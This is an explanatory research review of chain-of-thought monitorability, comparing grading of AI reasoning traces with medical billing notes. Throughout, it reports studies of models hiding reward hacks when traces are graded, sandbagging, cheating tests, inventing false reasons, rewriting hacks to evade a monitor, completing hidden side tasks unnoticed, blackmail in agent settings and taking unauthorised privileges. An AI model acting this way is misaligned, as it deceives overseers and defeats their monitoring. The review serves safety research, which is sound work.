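- **Intervention:** they change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint or a patient's own diagnosis, and compare the model's answers with and without it. The monitor has to detect the influence.
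- **Process:** they choose mathematics and physics problems with only a few known routes to the answer. If the model gets one right, it almost certainly used one of those routes, and the monitor has to find it in the trace.
- **Outcome property:** they set tasks in which the result itself reveals what the model did. If a program passes tests that no honest program could pass, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to detect that.

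The basic score, called g-mean², is

true positive rate × true negative rate.

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag. The score is the product of the two rates, so a monitor that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero.

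Guan and colleagues chose g-mean² because the more common F1 score changes with how often the behaviour occurs. F1 combines the true positive rate with precision, the share of flags that are right. Suppose a monitor is right 99% of the time on both cheating and honest attempts. If half of 10,000 attempts involve cheating, its F1 score is 0.99. If only 100 do, it catches 99 of them but also flags 99 honest attempts, so half its flags are wrong and its F1 score falls to about 0.66. Its g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases. A developer comparing two models that cheat at different rates needs a score that doesn't change just because the rates differ.

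Hints need a further adjustment, because a model might have chosen the hinted option anyway. In an example from the paper, a model guesses among four options and picks D 25% of the time. With a hint pointing to D, it picks D 85% of the time. The hint must account for at least the rise of 60 points, which is 71% of the D answers, but nobody can tell which ones. The monitor therefore gets full marks for detection if it flags at least 71% of them, and proportionally less if it flags fewer. This rate replaces the true positive rate in the formula, and the second factor becomes

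√(true negative rate with the hint × true negative rate without it),

so a monitor cannot do well by being accurate only when there is no hint.

The adjustment works badly when a hint has almost no effect. Guan and colleagues found in their April 2026 release that this had caused a false alarm. Late in one training run, monitorability seemed to fall on a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging, but random variation made the intervention look effective on some questions, and the monitor lost marks for missing an influence that was not there. The researchers now use 60% of the samples for each question to decide whether the effect is real and the other 40% to calculate the score. Under this rule, too few questions qualified after about step 600 to report a result.

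The score can mislead for other reasons:

- A low score may be the monitor's fault, for instance if it does not understand the language of the trace.
- A high score may owe nothing to the trace if the model's actions give the behaviour away. The researchers therefore also test monitors that see only the actions.
- The labels can be wrong. If a supposedly impossible programming task has an honest solution, a monitor that correctly sees no cheating loses marks.
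- The process evaluations have no reliable negative cases, so the researchers set the true negative rate to 1. A monitor that always claimed to have found a valid route would score perfectly. To guard against this, they check their monitors on handwritten examples in which the route is missing.

On most of OpenAI's tests of misbehaviour, the monitor missed little. The main exception was a set of tasks with broken tools or missing essential information, where the model could misbehave just by claiming to have finished, which takes no written planning.

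### Why the tests disagree

The tests measure different properties, and a trace can have one without another. This table shows their likely results in three hypothetical cases.

| Trace | Cutting it short | Reading the activations | Checking the steps | Asking a monitor about cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct explanation of a fact the model already knew | Answer stays the same | Answer present from the start | Valid | Correctly finds none |
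| Long working on a hard problem, with a wrong step that does not affect the result | Answer changes | Answer appears late | Invalid | Correctly finds none |
| "I'll make the tests pass by skipping them", followed by exactly that | Model may cheat anyway | Decision may be present early | Nothing to check | Catches it |

A model's explanation of a fact it already knows can look performative when researchers cut it short, but sound when they check its steps. A model's written plan to skip the tests might not cause the cheating, but it is the trace a safety team would most want to have.

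*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) divides faithfulness into sufficiency, completeness and necessity. Roughly, a trace is sufficient if it is enough to determine the answer, complete if the answer draws on nothing outside it, and necessary if the answer depends on it. The paper finds one of its own measures of necessity too biased to rely on alone. Measures of faithfulness can also disagree often. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applies two of them to models' explanations of their answers. On one set of questions, the two measures gave opposite verdicts in 48% of cases, averaged over four models.

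A model can also depend on its trace and then give different reasons for its answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a model to list the five greatest scientists of the 20th century and inserted a sentence at the start of its reasoning. The sentence was an instruction to leave out Einstein because he was human and the model hated humans. Across 50 such questions, DeepSeek-R1 included the expected name 99.7% of the time without an inserted sentence and 26.4% with one.

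When the researchers asked why Einstein was missing from the answer, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the inserted reason only 5.1% of the time. It more often invented a harmless reason, such as wanting a variety of fields. The trace had clearly influenced the answer, and anyone reading it would have seen why Einstein was missing, but the model's later explanation was unreliable. But the researchers wrote the decisive sentence themselves, so the result may not hold for reasons that a model produces on its own.

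### What an early answer does not show

If an answer appears early in the activations, the later text was probably unnecessary for reaching it, but this does not show why the model wrote that text. The simplest explanation is that the question was easy and the model had learned to write at length before answering any question. Boppana and colleagues point out that developers mostly train reasoning models to get answers right. Rewarding correct answers discourages text that leads to wrong ones, but does little to discourage extra text after the model has reached an answer.

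Shortcuts can also make a model commit early. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) created three kinds of shortcut for mathematics problems: a professor's supposed answer in the prompt, training questions numbered with their own answers, and a faulty checker that accepted any multiple of five. Models that took the shortcuts tended to become confident of their answers earlier than models that solved the problems. For a 3-billion-parameter model, early confidence distinguished shortcut-taking from problem-solving with a score of 0.78 for the professor's answer and about 0.9 for the faulty checker, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

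The shortcut that used the professor's answer worked without any extra training. For the other two, the reward during training depended on the final answer. The faulty checker caused the early commitment by misgrading answers, but nobody had rewarded the text that followed for looking thoughtful.

Li and colleagues also found these mismatches in models without special reasoning training. They compared three Qwen2.5 models with versions of them that had been through DeepSeek-R1's training process. After the reasoning training, agreement between activations and text was almost the same at 7 billion parameters, higher at 14 billion, and lower at 32 billion. If that training were the main cause of performative text, agreement should have fallen at all three sizes. The comparison can't isolate the effect of a grade, because the process combined several kinds of training.

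The results on recall and science questions resemble what Berdahl and colleagues found in emergency departments, where unsupported examinations were concentrated in the parts of a note least relevant to the patient's complaint. DeepSeek-R1's surplus text was likewise concentrated on questions it could answer without written reasoning. In both cases, the record was more reliable where the work depended on it.

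But the doctors' unsupported entries were in the same notes as accurate ones, whereas Boppana and colleagues compared different kinds of question. GPT-OSS-20B's late rechecking is a closer match, because it came in the same traces as reasoning that did affect the answer. The inaccuracies also differ. A note of an examination that never happened is false, whereas everything DeepSeek-R1 wrote on its third pass through the four options may have been true, and only the impression that it was still deciding was wrong. The likeness is weakest on cause. An entry about a patient's eardrums counted towards the fee under the payment rules, but nobody has shown that going over the options again earned DeepSeek-R1 any reward.

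## Causes other than grading, and the limits of the comparison

Traces can become less informative even when no grader reads them. Better models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Rewarding the answer can change what a model does without changing its trace much, and models trained on other models' traces can pick up those models' habits.

### Reasoning without writing

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text. Developers track its progress with a measure called perplexity,

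exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th of N tokens before seeing it. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens, so a lower number is better.

Models with lower perplexity are also better at solving problems without a trace, according to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Some changes to a model's architecture improve this ability too. The blogger draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gives the example of a looped transformer, which sends its activations through the same layers several times and so can take more steps before it has to write anything. OpenAI's Astra reportedly has this design.

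OpenAI measured how well models perform without a reasoning trace and how well they control what a trace contains. It calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that could solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning. OpenAI nevertheless concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces.

Tests of recent models also suggest that models are becoming harder to monitor. Astra's system card, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's traces contained less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster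 than we anticipated". UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes models that increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of pretraining, because each new model also differs from the last in its data and its reinforcement learning.

This also makes grading riskier because, as Baker and colleagues expected, a model that can take a shortcut without writing about it can drop the plan from its trace and keep the same score.

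### Rewards on the answer alone

Yan and Hewitt tested whether a flawed reward on the answer is enough to make traces misleading. They trained pairs of models from the same starting point, one with a correct reward and one with a reward for something the prompt did not ask for. Neither reward depended on the trace. There were three tasks:

- The model had to answer within a word limit, and the flawed reward paid for exceeding it.
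- The model had to divide a score between two responses that people had liked equally, and the flawed reward paid for favouring the one from Google's Gemini over the one from Claude.
- The model had to write a program, and the flawed reward paid only if the program passed some of its tests and failed others.

The models trained with flawed rewards showed the unwanted behaviour in 87% of their outputs on average, compared with 5% for the control models. A monitor that read the traces flagged only 18% of those outputs. Its average g-mean² score was 0.13, worse than flagging half of all outputs at random. Replacing a weak monitor with a stronger one raised the score by only 0.09.

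In the word-limit task, the models wrote up to three times the permitted length while discussing in their traces how to stay within it. In the scoring task, they rarely mentioned in their traces which company's model had written a response. In some programming runs, the trace shrank to a phrase such as "Output code".

The word-limit traces seem to have kept addressing the prompt while training changed the output. OpenAI's penalised model, by contrast, stopped mentioning its shortcut because mentioning it reduced its reward. The effect also did not require the prompt to contradict the reward. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, the average score fell only slightly, from 0.21 to 0.19. The score rose for GPT-OSS-120B, whose traces listed the many topics it was about to cover and so indicated that the answer would be long.

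A model needs little reasoning to write too much or to prefer Gemini, so these results apply best to simple habits. When the programming traces included a draft of the program, the monitor could often detect that the draft was wrong.

Even a correct reward on the answer does not ensure that the trace contributes to it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured the causal importance of its traces as

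(1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T).

Here pₖ is the probability that the model gives to its final answer after the first k of the trace's T tokens, and JS (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how far that probability is from its value at the end, p_T. The score is zero if the model is equally sure of its final answer throughout the trace. They also measured sufficiency by checking whether another model drew the same answer from the trace alone as from the trace and the question together.

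The causal importance of the traces fell on 19 of the 40 tasks during training, and their sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Where both ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well or better. On a matrix-rearrangement task, for instance, accuracy improved while the traces shrank to outline plans. Many of the traces that mattered little after training had also mattered little before it, so training had often failed to create reliance on the trace rather than destroying existing reliance.

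*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports a related decline in models that answer questions about images. The share of responses with correct reasoning that agreed with the answer often fell as training went on.

A reasoning record can therefore go wrong even when it isn't graded. But rewarding the answer is also a form of grading, and these experiments fit the broader claim that training favours whatever raises the score and leaves the rest of the text unconstrained.

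Grading the trace can still make matters worse. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon on a small Google training run in which the reward had access to the trace. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent even as signs of hacking in the solutions increased. In a comparable run where the reward had no access to the trace, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. These results agree with OpenAI's experiment, and together they are good evidence that grading the trace can lead a model to leave its hacks unmentioned when grading the answer alone would not.

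### When ordinary training helps

Training on answers can also make traces more useful to a monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) reports on two small reasoning models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, trained with rewards for correct answers and the right format. The main test was whether a monitor could tell from the trace that a hint had changed the answer. The table gives the change in g-mean², averaged over both models.

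| Training problems | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All types together | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures are the models' highest, so they make the first 300 steps look somewhat better than they were. The averages also hide some losses. Training the larger model on science made its traces slightly less monitorable on science questions and much less monitorable on programming questions.

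Instruction-following problems, where the answer has to satisfy explicit constraints, helped most. The larger model's peak score was 0.64 when the researchers added 600 steps of these problems after general training, and 0.54 without them. Problems the model seldom solved helped least. The smaller model averaged 0.21 after training on hard mathematics and 0.39 after easy mathematics, perhaps because it received too few rewards on the hard problems to develop consistent reasoning.

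It is less clear that the models relied more on what they wrote. Monitorability rose as their outputs became less varied and as they paid more attention to the prompt, but it tended to fall as they paid more attention to the trace while writing the answer. Since the hints were in the prompt, a model could do well on this test by attending closely to it. Xiong and colleagues warn of a "false sense of monitorability". They found some reassurance when they altered the conclusion at the end of a draft. Versions of the larger model with higher monitorability scores were more likely to follow the altered draft, though the link was less consistent in the smaller model.

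Raising the maximum response length during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered the smaller model's average score from 0.36 to 0.29. Guan and colleagues found that longer traces are typically more monitorable, but they varied how long already-trained models reasoned. A model may reveal more when it reasons for longer, yet learn to ramble more if training allows longer responses.

### Control over traces

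A model that cannot control its trace may be less able to hide a plan from a monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about the trace, such as writing it in lowercase or avoiding a certain word. No leading model complied more than 15.4% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions in 2.7% of its traces but 61.9% of its final outputs.

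The models usually understood the instruction. They often noted in the trace that they were breaking it, then broke it again. Telling them that someone was monitoring the trace raised compliance only slightly. Training models to reason seemed to reduce their control over the trace. This pattern appeared in four model families, and the compliance of one 7-billion-parameter model fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

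These results no longer describe the leading models as a group. Cheng reported in October 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any other current model. Nobody knew this when the model was released because the test did not yet exist. UK AISI has found that newer models are better at controlling their reasoning when asked. OpenAI reported in November that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase control. The March study found the opposite trend, so developers can't rely on reinforcement learning to keep control low.

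Following an instruction about lowercase letters is also a different task from concealing a plan. OpenAI acknowledged that its tasks might overestimate or underestimate the ability that matters, and that it did not know why control was low.

### Inherited traces

Developers often train a model (the student) to imitate the traces of a stronger one (the teacher). The student learns the teacher's style, whatever produced it. If grading shaped the teacher's traces, the student's traces could show the effects of grading even if they were never graded themselves.

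Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict the products of chemical reactions, using 40,000 traces by Kimi K3, a much stronger model. Before this training, every trace by Qwen3-8B contained a phrase such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". Afterwards only 13% did, close to the 11% of Kimi K3's traces that did.

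The teacher, Kimi K3, could see the correct product when it wrote its traces. Some prompts left out the chemical that drives the reaction. When Kimi K3 had to predict the products of those reactions itself, it typically concluded that nothing would happen, but when it was shown the product, it explained the reaction well. The student therefore learned from explanations written as if reasoning had led to the answer, though the teacher would often have missed that answer on its own.

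Those explanations still raised the student's accuracy from 1.2% to 31.0%, and after further training on its own correct answers it outperformed the teacher on these kinds of reaction. But the smooth progress of its traces is weak evidence of how sure it was. When asked to consider alternatives, it used phrases of reconsideration 2.4 times as often but was no more accurate.

Students also learn to write traces about as long as their teachers'. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), a student of Kimi K3 reasoned at about its teacher's length but did not match its performance. Cutting the teacher's traces short can do more harm than removing them. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), agents trained to carry out tasks on websites succeeded 41.5% of the time after training on full traces, 33.6% after training without traces, and 26.8% after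 training on traces with each block of reasoning cut to 250 characters. The last group may have learned to stop mid-thought.

A student can also pick up good habits. Yu and colleagues found that using a small set of high-quality traces before reinforcement learning substantially improved both causal importance and sufficiency.

A student model can also learn what a teacher model does without learning how it reasons. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained students on a teacher's actions with the space for reasoning left empty. When the students were allowed to reason again, they acted like the teacher but reasoned in their own style. A 4-billion-parameter student's success rate on a set of app-based tasks rose from 7% to 18%. A student might learn a teacher's shortcut in the same way and write reasoning unrelated to it.

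Other kinds of imitation can have similar effects. Anwar and colleagues list fine-tuning on synthetic documents as one of three ways the traces they studied had become harder to monitor, along with compression and training against a monitor.

### Thinking in the text and writing afterwards

A clinician usually examines the patient and reaches a decision before writing the note, whereas a model may reach its decision by writing the trace. Altering a trace partway through can change the model's answer. Altering a note after the consultation can mislead the next doctor, but it can't change the diagnosis already made.

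Demands for shorter records therefore carry different risks for people and models. Doctors told to halve the length of their notes can still think for as long as before, but a length penalty on a model may remove some of the thinking itself, as Anwar and colleagues' compression experiment suggested.

The difference is a matter of degree. A judge who drafts a decision may discover that the reasons don't hold up, and a doctor may notice a gap while filling in a form. A model's answer may be fixed before its trace begins, as DeepSeek-R1's often was on recall questions. Such a trace resembles a note that a doctor writes after a visit, so the evidence on padded and generic notes is most relevant to traces of this kind and less relevant to long reasoning on a hard problem, where a careless step can make the answer wrong.

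### Foresight and liability

Professionals who have never been audited can still change what they write because an audit is possible. A doctor who knows they could lose their licence over a false note may write more honestly, or more defensively, even if auditors check only one note in a thousand.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the rewards its attempts receive. If a developer checked one attempt in a thousand, more than 99% of groups of eight attempts would contain no check, and any shortcut in those groups would earn its full reward. A very heavy penalty could offset this on average, but the model would have to receive it many times to learn from it. The developer could instead describe the audit in the prompt, though OpenAI's test gives little reason to expect a large change in the trace.

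Selection can also produce suitable wording without any intention to deceive. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure the training pressures that make some of a model's traits more common. Such an explanation needs no motive, and professionals don't always have one either. Surgeons clicked through templates out of habit, and Judge Younger thought New York officers had found their "dropsy" story by trial and error. But an officer can understand why the story works and prepare it for the next case, and a court can cross-examine the officer and punish a lie.

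A court can't punish a model as it would a person, so liability has to fall on the people who build or use it. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) argues that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability. A hospital that relied on a model's diagnosis would struggle to show the basis for it if the trace left that out. Asking the model afterwards would not settle the matter, because models can invent reasons for their answers.

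### Which lessons carry over

Despite these differences, wording that takes less effort than the work it describes can spread in both settings if a grader rewards it, whether a doctor chooses it, a template supplies it or training selects it. Both settings also require outside evidence, because neither a note nor a trace can be verified from its text alone. Berdahl and colleagues needed observers in the room, and OpenAI needed tasks that revealed altered tests.

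In both cases, habits may persist after the rule that produced them changes. Surgical templates still included a count of body systems after the count had stopped affecting most fees. Similarly, a developer who stops grading traces could still pass the habits on by training the next model on old traces, although none of the experiments on inherited traces tested this directly.

Lessons about deterrence and blame carry over poorly from people to models. Occasional audits with severe penalties may deter a lawyer but have little effect on a model in training. Deciding whether a doctor's false note is fraud requires judging what the doctor knew, but a developer can correct a misleading trace without first deciding whether the model meant to mislead anyone.

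Experiments on models show that grading can make a record stop reflecting how a decision was made, but they can't show that Medicare's rules caused a particular resident to record an examination that never took place. Researchers can train two copies of a model on the same problems, change only the reward, and run each copy on the same case as often as they like, but nobody can repeat a consultation under a different payment rule. Doctors' false entries also aren't evidence that a grade produced any particular model's trace.

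## Keeping the record out of the grade

If grading a record distorts it, the simplest remedy is to grade something else. Medicare tried this when it stopped counting the symptoms a doctor reviewed and the organs they examined, and AI developers try it when they leave the reasoning trace out of the reward. This is easier for developers because a program can test a model's answer without reading its trace. Medicare pays for consultations it can't observe, so it still depends on something the doctor writes.

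### The new payment rules

On 1 January 2021, Medicare stopped using the history and physical examination to set the fee for an office visit. It extended the change to emergency department visits and most hospital visits on 1 January 2023. Doctors still record both, but only to the extent they consider medically relevant.

For an office visit, the doctor can now charge either by time or by the complexity of the decisions. Time once meant only the minutes spent face to face with the patient, as Miksanek, Edwards and colleagues (2022) explain in *Association of Time-Based Billing With Evaluation and Management Revenue for Outpatient Visits*. It now includes reading records, writing the note and coordinating care on the same day. Complexity ranges from straightforward to high, depending on the patient's problems, the data the doctor must consider and the risks. In emergency departments, the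 fee depends on the decision-making part of the note.

### Less effort but little time saved

*Physician Electronic Health Record Use* (Maisel, Thombley and colleagues, 2023) used software logs to measure how long 18,392 American doctors spent writing notes before and after the 2021 change.

| Specialty | Minutes per visit, late 2020 | Minutes per visit, late 2021 | Change in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
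| Internal medicine | 5.99 | 5.72 | −16.2 |
| Family medicine | 5.66 | 5.43 | −13.8 |
| Cardiology | 4.39 | 4.18 | −12.6 |
| Orthopaedics | 2.53 | 2.43 | −6.6 |

These are falls of 4% to 5%, and all four are smaller than the 19 seconds that Medicare had predicted. Even these falls may overstate the reform's effect, because writing time was already gradually falling before 2021 and the study had no comparison group of doctors under the old rules. In the first four months after the change, writing time stayed the same in three specialties and rose by about 5 seconds in family medicine. Over the full year, more than 40% of doctors in each specialty did not reduce their writing time.

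The saving may have been small partly because the text produced under the old rules took little time to write. A template can fill in a review of 14 body systems with one click, so leaving it out saves almost no time. For the same reason, writing time is a poor guide to the length of the notes, which Maisel and colleagues did not measure. Notes could have become much shorter or stayed as long as before, with little difference in writing time. At least some notes kept the old text, as Lee and colleagues' surgical templates did.

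Doctors did notice a difference. In *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes*, Maisel, Thombley and colleagues (2025) asked primary care doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, how the reform had changed the time and effort they spent on each part of the note. These are the answers from 85 doctors.

| Part of the note | Significant decrease | Moderate decrease | No change | Increase |
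|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of systems | 60% | 24% | 16% | 0% |
| History of the present illness and examination | 7% | 34% | 56% | 2% |
| Assessment and plan | 0% | 5% | 68% | 27% |

The largest relief was in the review of systems, where Berdahl and colleagues had found that recordings confirmed fewer than half of the entries. In the assessment and plan, a doctor sets out what they think is wrong and what they intend to do. Maisel and colleagues treated it as a comparison section that the reform had not changed, but the decisions recorded there now help set the fee. The 27% who reported more effort there may have had more time for useful reasoning or been writing to satisfy the new rule.

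The logs did not match the doctors' impressions. Logged writing time fell from 31.6 to 30.4 minutes per visit, a drop that could be chance. (These times are much longer than those in the national study, which used a different measure.) The doctors who reported the most relief were not the ones whose logged time had fallen most. They may have found the work less tiring without finishing it sooner, or spent the saved time on other parts of the note. The hospital had also trained them on the new rules, which may have led them to expect some relief.

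Fifty-six of the doctors rated the purpose of their notes before and after the reform, on a scale from 1 (mostly billing) to 10 (mostly patient care). The average rose from 5.7 to 6.3, which is the intended direction. The result is weak, though, because it is statistically significant only if one assumes in advance that the rating could not have fallen. The American Medical Association, which publishes the billing codes, funded the survey and had employed three of its authors.

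### Paying for minutes

Charging by time comes closest to taking the text out of the grade, since the note has to support only a number of minutes. Miksanek and colleagues modelled how it would affect the income of a full-time primary care doctor who works eight hours a day, 220 days a year. They assumed that new-patient visits take twice as long as return visits.

| Length of a return visit | Yearly revenue when charging by decision-making | Yearly revenue when charging by time |
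|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $846,000 | $568,000 |
| 15 minutes | $564,000 | $400,000 |
| 20 minutes | $423,000 | $459,000 |
| 30 minutes | $282,000 | $451,000 |
| 45 minutes | $188,000 | $410,000 |

Doctors who bill by decision-making earn more by seeing more patients. Billing by time largely removes that advantage, so doctors can spend longer with each patient without losing much revenue. The model exaggerates the profit from very short visits because it assumes that doctors bill them at the same levels as longer ones, which Miksanek and colleagues consider unlikely. At 20 minutes, close to the average length of a real visit, the two methods bring in similar amounts.

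Doctors paid by time have much the same incentives as lawyers who bill by the hour. Revenue in the model drops from $459,000 to $386,000 when return visits lengthen from 20 to 25 minutes, mainly because both lengths fall in the same payment band. A doctor who has spent 19 minutes on a patient therefore has a reason to record 20. Time spent writing the note counts towards the total, so a doctor who writes slowly can earn more than one who writes quickly. Miksanek and colleagues warn that paying for time may reward inefficiency. Software logs could check the minutes spent typing, but not those spent talking to a patient or phoning a colleague.

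### Paying for written reasoning

A doctor who bills by decision-making still has to write notes that justify the fee. *Evaluating Billing Code Distributions in the Emergency Department* (Coleska, Meeker and colleagues, 2025) compared bills from five American emergency departments in the first three months of 2023 with those from the same months of the two previous years. After adjustment, visits at level 4 were 1.40 times as common as before, and visits at level 5, the highest ordinary level, were 1.17 times as common. Before adjustment, the share of visits billed at level 4 rose by about 7 percentage points and the share at level 5 by about 1.5, while the share at level 3 fell by about 8.

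Patients had probably not become sicker. The reform didn't change the rules for critical care, and the share of visits billed as critical care stayed the same. Three companies assigned the codes, so one company's habits can't explain the result.

Coleska and colleagues think the new rules give credit for work the old ones ignored. A doctor treating a minor muscle or bone injury might once have billed level 1 or 2. The same visit can now reach level 3 if the note explains why the doctor did not order a scan, or why they considered a strong painkiller but decided against it. The departments had also prepared their staff with videos, a tip sheet and "dot phrases", short codes that expand into ready-made text.

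A sentence such as "I considered an X-ray but it was not needed" may record a careful judgement that helps the next clinician. But a doctor who never thought about an X-ray could write the same sentence, and it would fit most patients with a sprained ankle. Under the old rules, an observer could at least see whether a doctor had looked into a patient's ears, but nobody can watch a doctor consider a scan and reject it. The reform moved the grade onto written reasoning, which made some of the graded claims more useful to clinicians but harder to check. Others remain easy to check, because a prescription or a test leaves its own record.

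It is not yet clear whether this text has inflated. Higher bills could mean that doctors are padding their reasoning or that the old rules undervalued it. Coleska and colleagues counted billing codes and did not read the notes. A better test would be to ask doctors right after a visit which options they had considered, then compare their answers with the notes they go on to write.

Billing levels for office visits also rose just after the 2021 reform, according to a study cited by Miksanek and colleagues, who take the rise as a sign that doctors respond to payment rules. Part of the rise may be legitimate, because doctors could now charge for time that Medicare had not previously paid for.

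### Leaving the trace out of the reward

For a developer, the equivalent policy is to give the grader the answer without the trace and keep trace monitors' verdicts out of the reward. In an update to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, which reports the model's tests, Anthropic (2025) said it had still avoided training on traces. In an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, it added that it did not directly train against its alignment audits or the monitors it uses during training and deployment.

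The main drawback of the policy is that a developer who finds bad behaviour can't simply penalise it wherever a monitor flags it. When Anthropic finds that a model has exploited a faulty task, it tries to repair the task. For subtler problems, it looks for the cause, builds a simple test that reproduces the behaviour, and writes training data that differ from the test. It keeps the original monitors out of this process so that it can use them to check whether the fix worked.

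This approach is slow. Anthropic took several months to develop a fix for its models, which had sometimes resorted to blackmail when acting as agents. It has deliberately left some other issues alone, including whistleblowing, because it has not studied their causes closely enough.

An experiment in the same report suggests that the policy protects the monitor's ability to catch reward hacking. Anthropic took examples of reward hacking that its monitor caught reliably and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to make detection less likely. When the model had one attempt at each, detection rates fell by between 1% and 60%, but the monitor still flagged every hack often enough to rate it a severe problem. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold.

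Anthropic calls the second test unrealistically harsh because the model never trains against this monitor. In such training, the model would not see the monitor's reasoning, but it could make far more than 50 attempts.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic still acts on what its monitors find, so those findings affect which tasks it repairs and which data it adds. After early versions of Mythos Preview behaved badly inside the company, Anthropic added tasks that penalised actions such as taking unauthorised privileges. It designed these tasks without testing the model repeatedly against its evaluations. The tasks gave no reward for finishing the job, so the model had nothing to gain by misbehaving more discreetly.

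### How traces reached the graders anyway

Anthropic admitted two exceptions to the policy in its April report. It had used filters with access to traces to help select some training text written by earlier models. More seriously, a technical error had given the reward code access to traces in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and some science and mathematics. In some cases the code passed the trace to a preference model, a grader trained to predict which responses people prefer. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

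*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes an earlier error of this kind, which exposed fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples to graders, mostly near the end of training. Traces from the older Claude Opus 4 had also reached graders, apparently because staff had not been clear about whether they wanted to avoid this. Redwood suspects that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them.

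Anthropic revised its estimates in August. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the new figures in *Anthropic Risk Report*: 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Opus 4.6. They count only exposed episodes that Anthropic trained on, which may be why the figure for Mythos Preview fell. Mowshowitz treats them as lower bounds. Anthropic acknowledged that it had thought it had removed almost all the leaks, but then found more. New controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%, according to a news item on Webull, an online brokerage.

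Redwood Research had contrasted Anthropic with OpenAI, which seemed to have kept its traces free of such pressure. OpenAI then found the same kind of fault in its own training when it scanned past runs with an automated system it had built to detect trace grading. Some graders had been able to read the traces of models it had since released. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of attempts.

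### Whether the exposure changed the models

Anthropic said in April that it did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. One cause for concern was SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to complete a side task alongside its main task without a monitor noticing. Earlier Claude models almost never managed this when they wrote long traces, but Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of cases. According to Mowshowitz, the August report concludes that the exposure substantially damaged the model's monitorability, though Anthropic saw no sign that its traces had become less faithful.

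The cause is hard to establish from this result because Mythos Preview was more capable than earlier models, and nobody trained a second copy without the error. On another test of secret side tasks, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than an earlier Claude Opus model, depending on the setting. It was worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret through a long conversation.

OpenAI reported more reassuring results, which Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines. OpenAI compared rewards from graders that could read the trace with rewards from graders that could not, and found no easily measured difference. Guan and colleagues' monitorability score also stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but did not repeat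 the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion. The reviewer estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news had raised about the risk of deploying the models. A large effect would probably have shown up in one of the tests, but a smaller one might not have.

The comparison of graders could have missed a small effect because graders disagree with one another anyway. OpenAI found that graders that saw the trace agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders that didn't see it but had slightly different instructions agreed with each other. If slightly different instructions change the verdict in, say, 3% of cases, this comparison can't rule out that the trace changes it in 1%.

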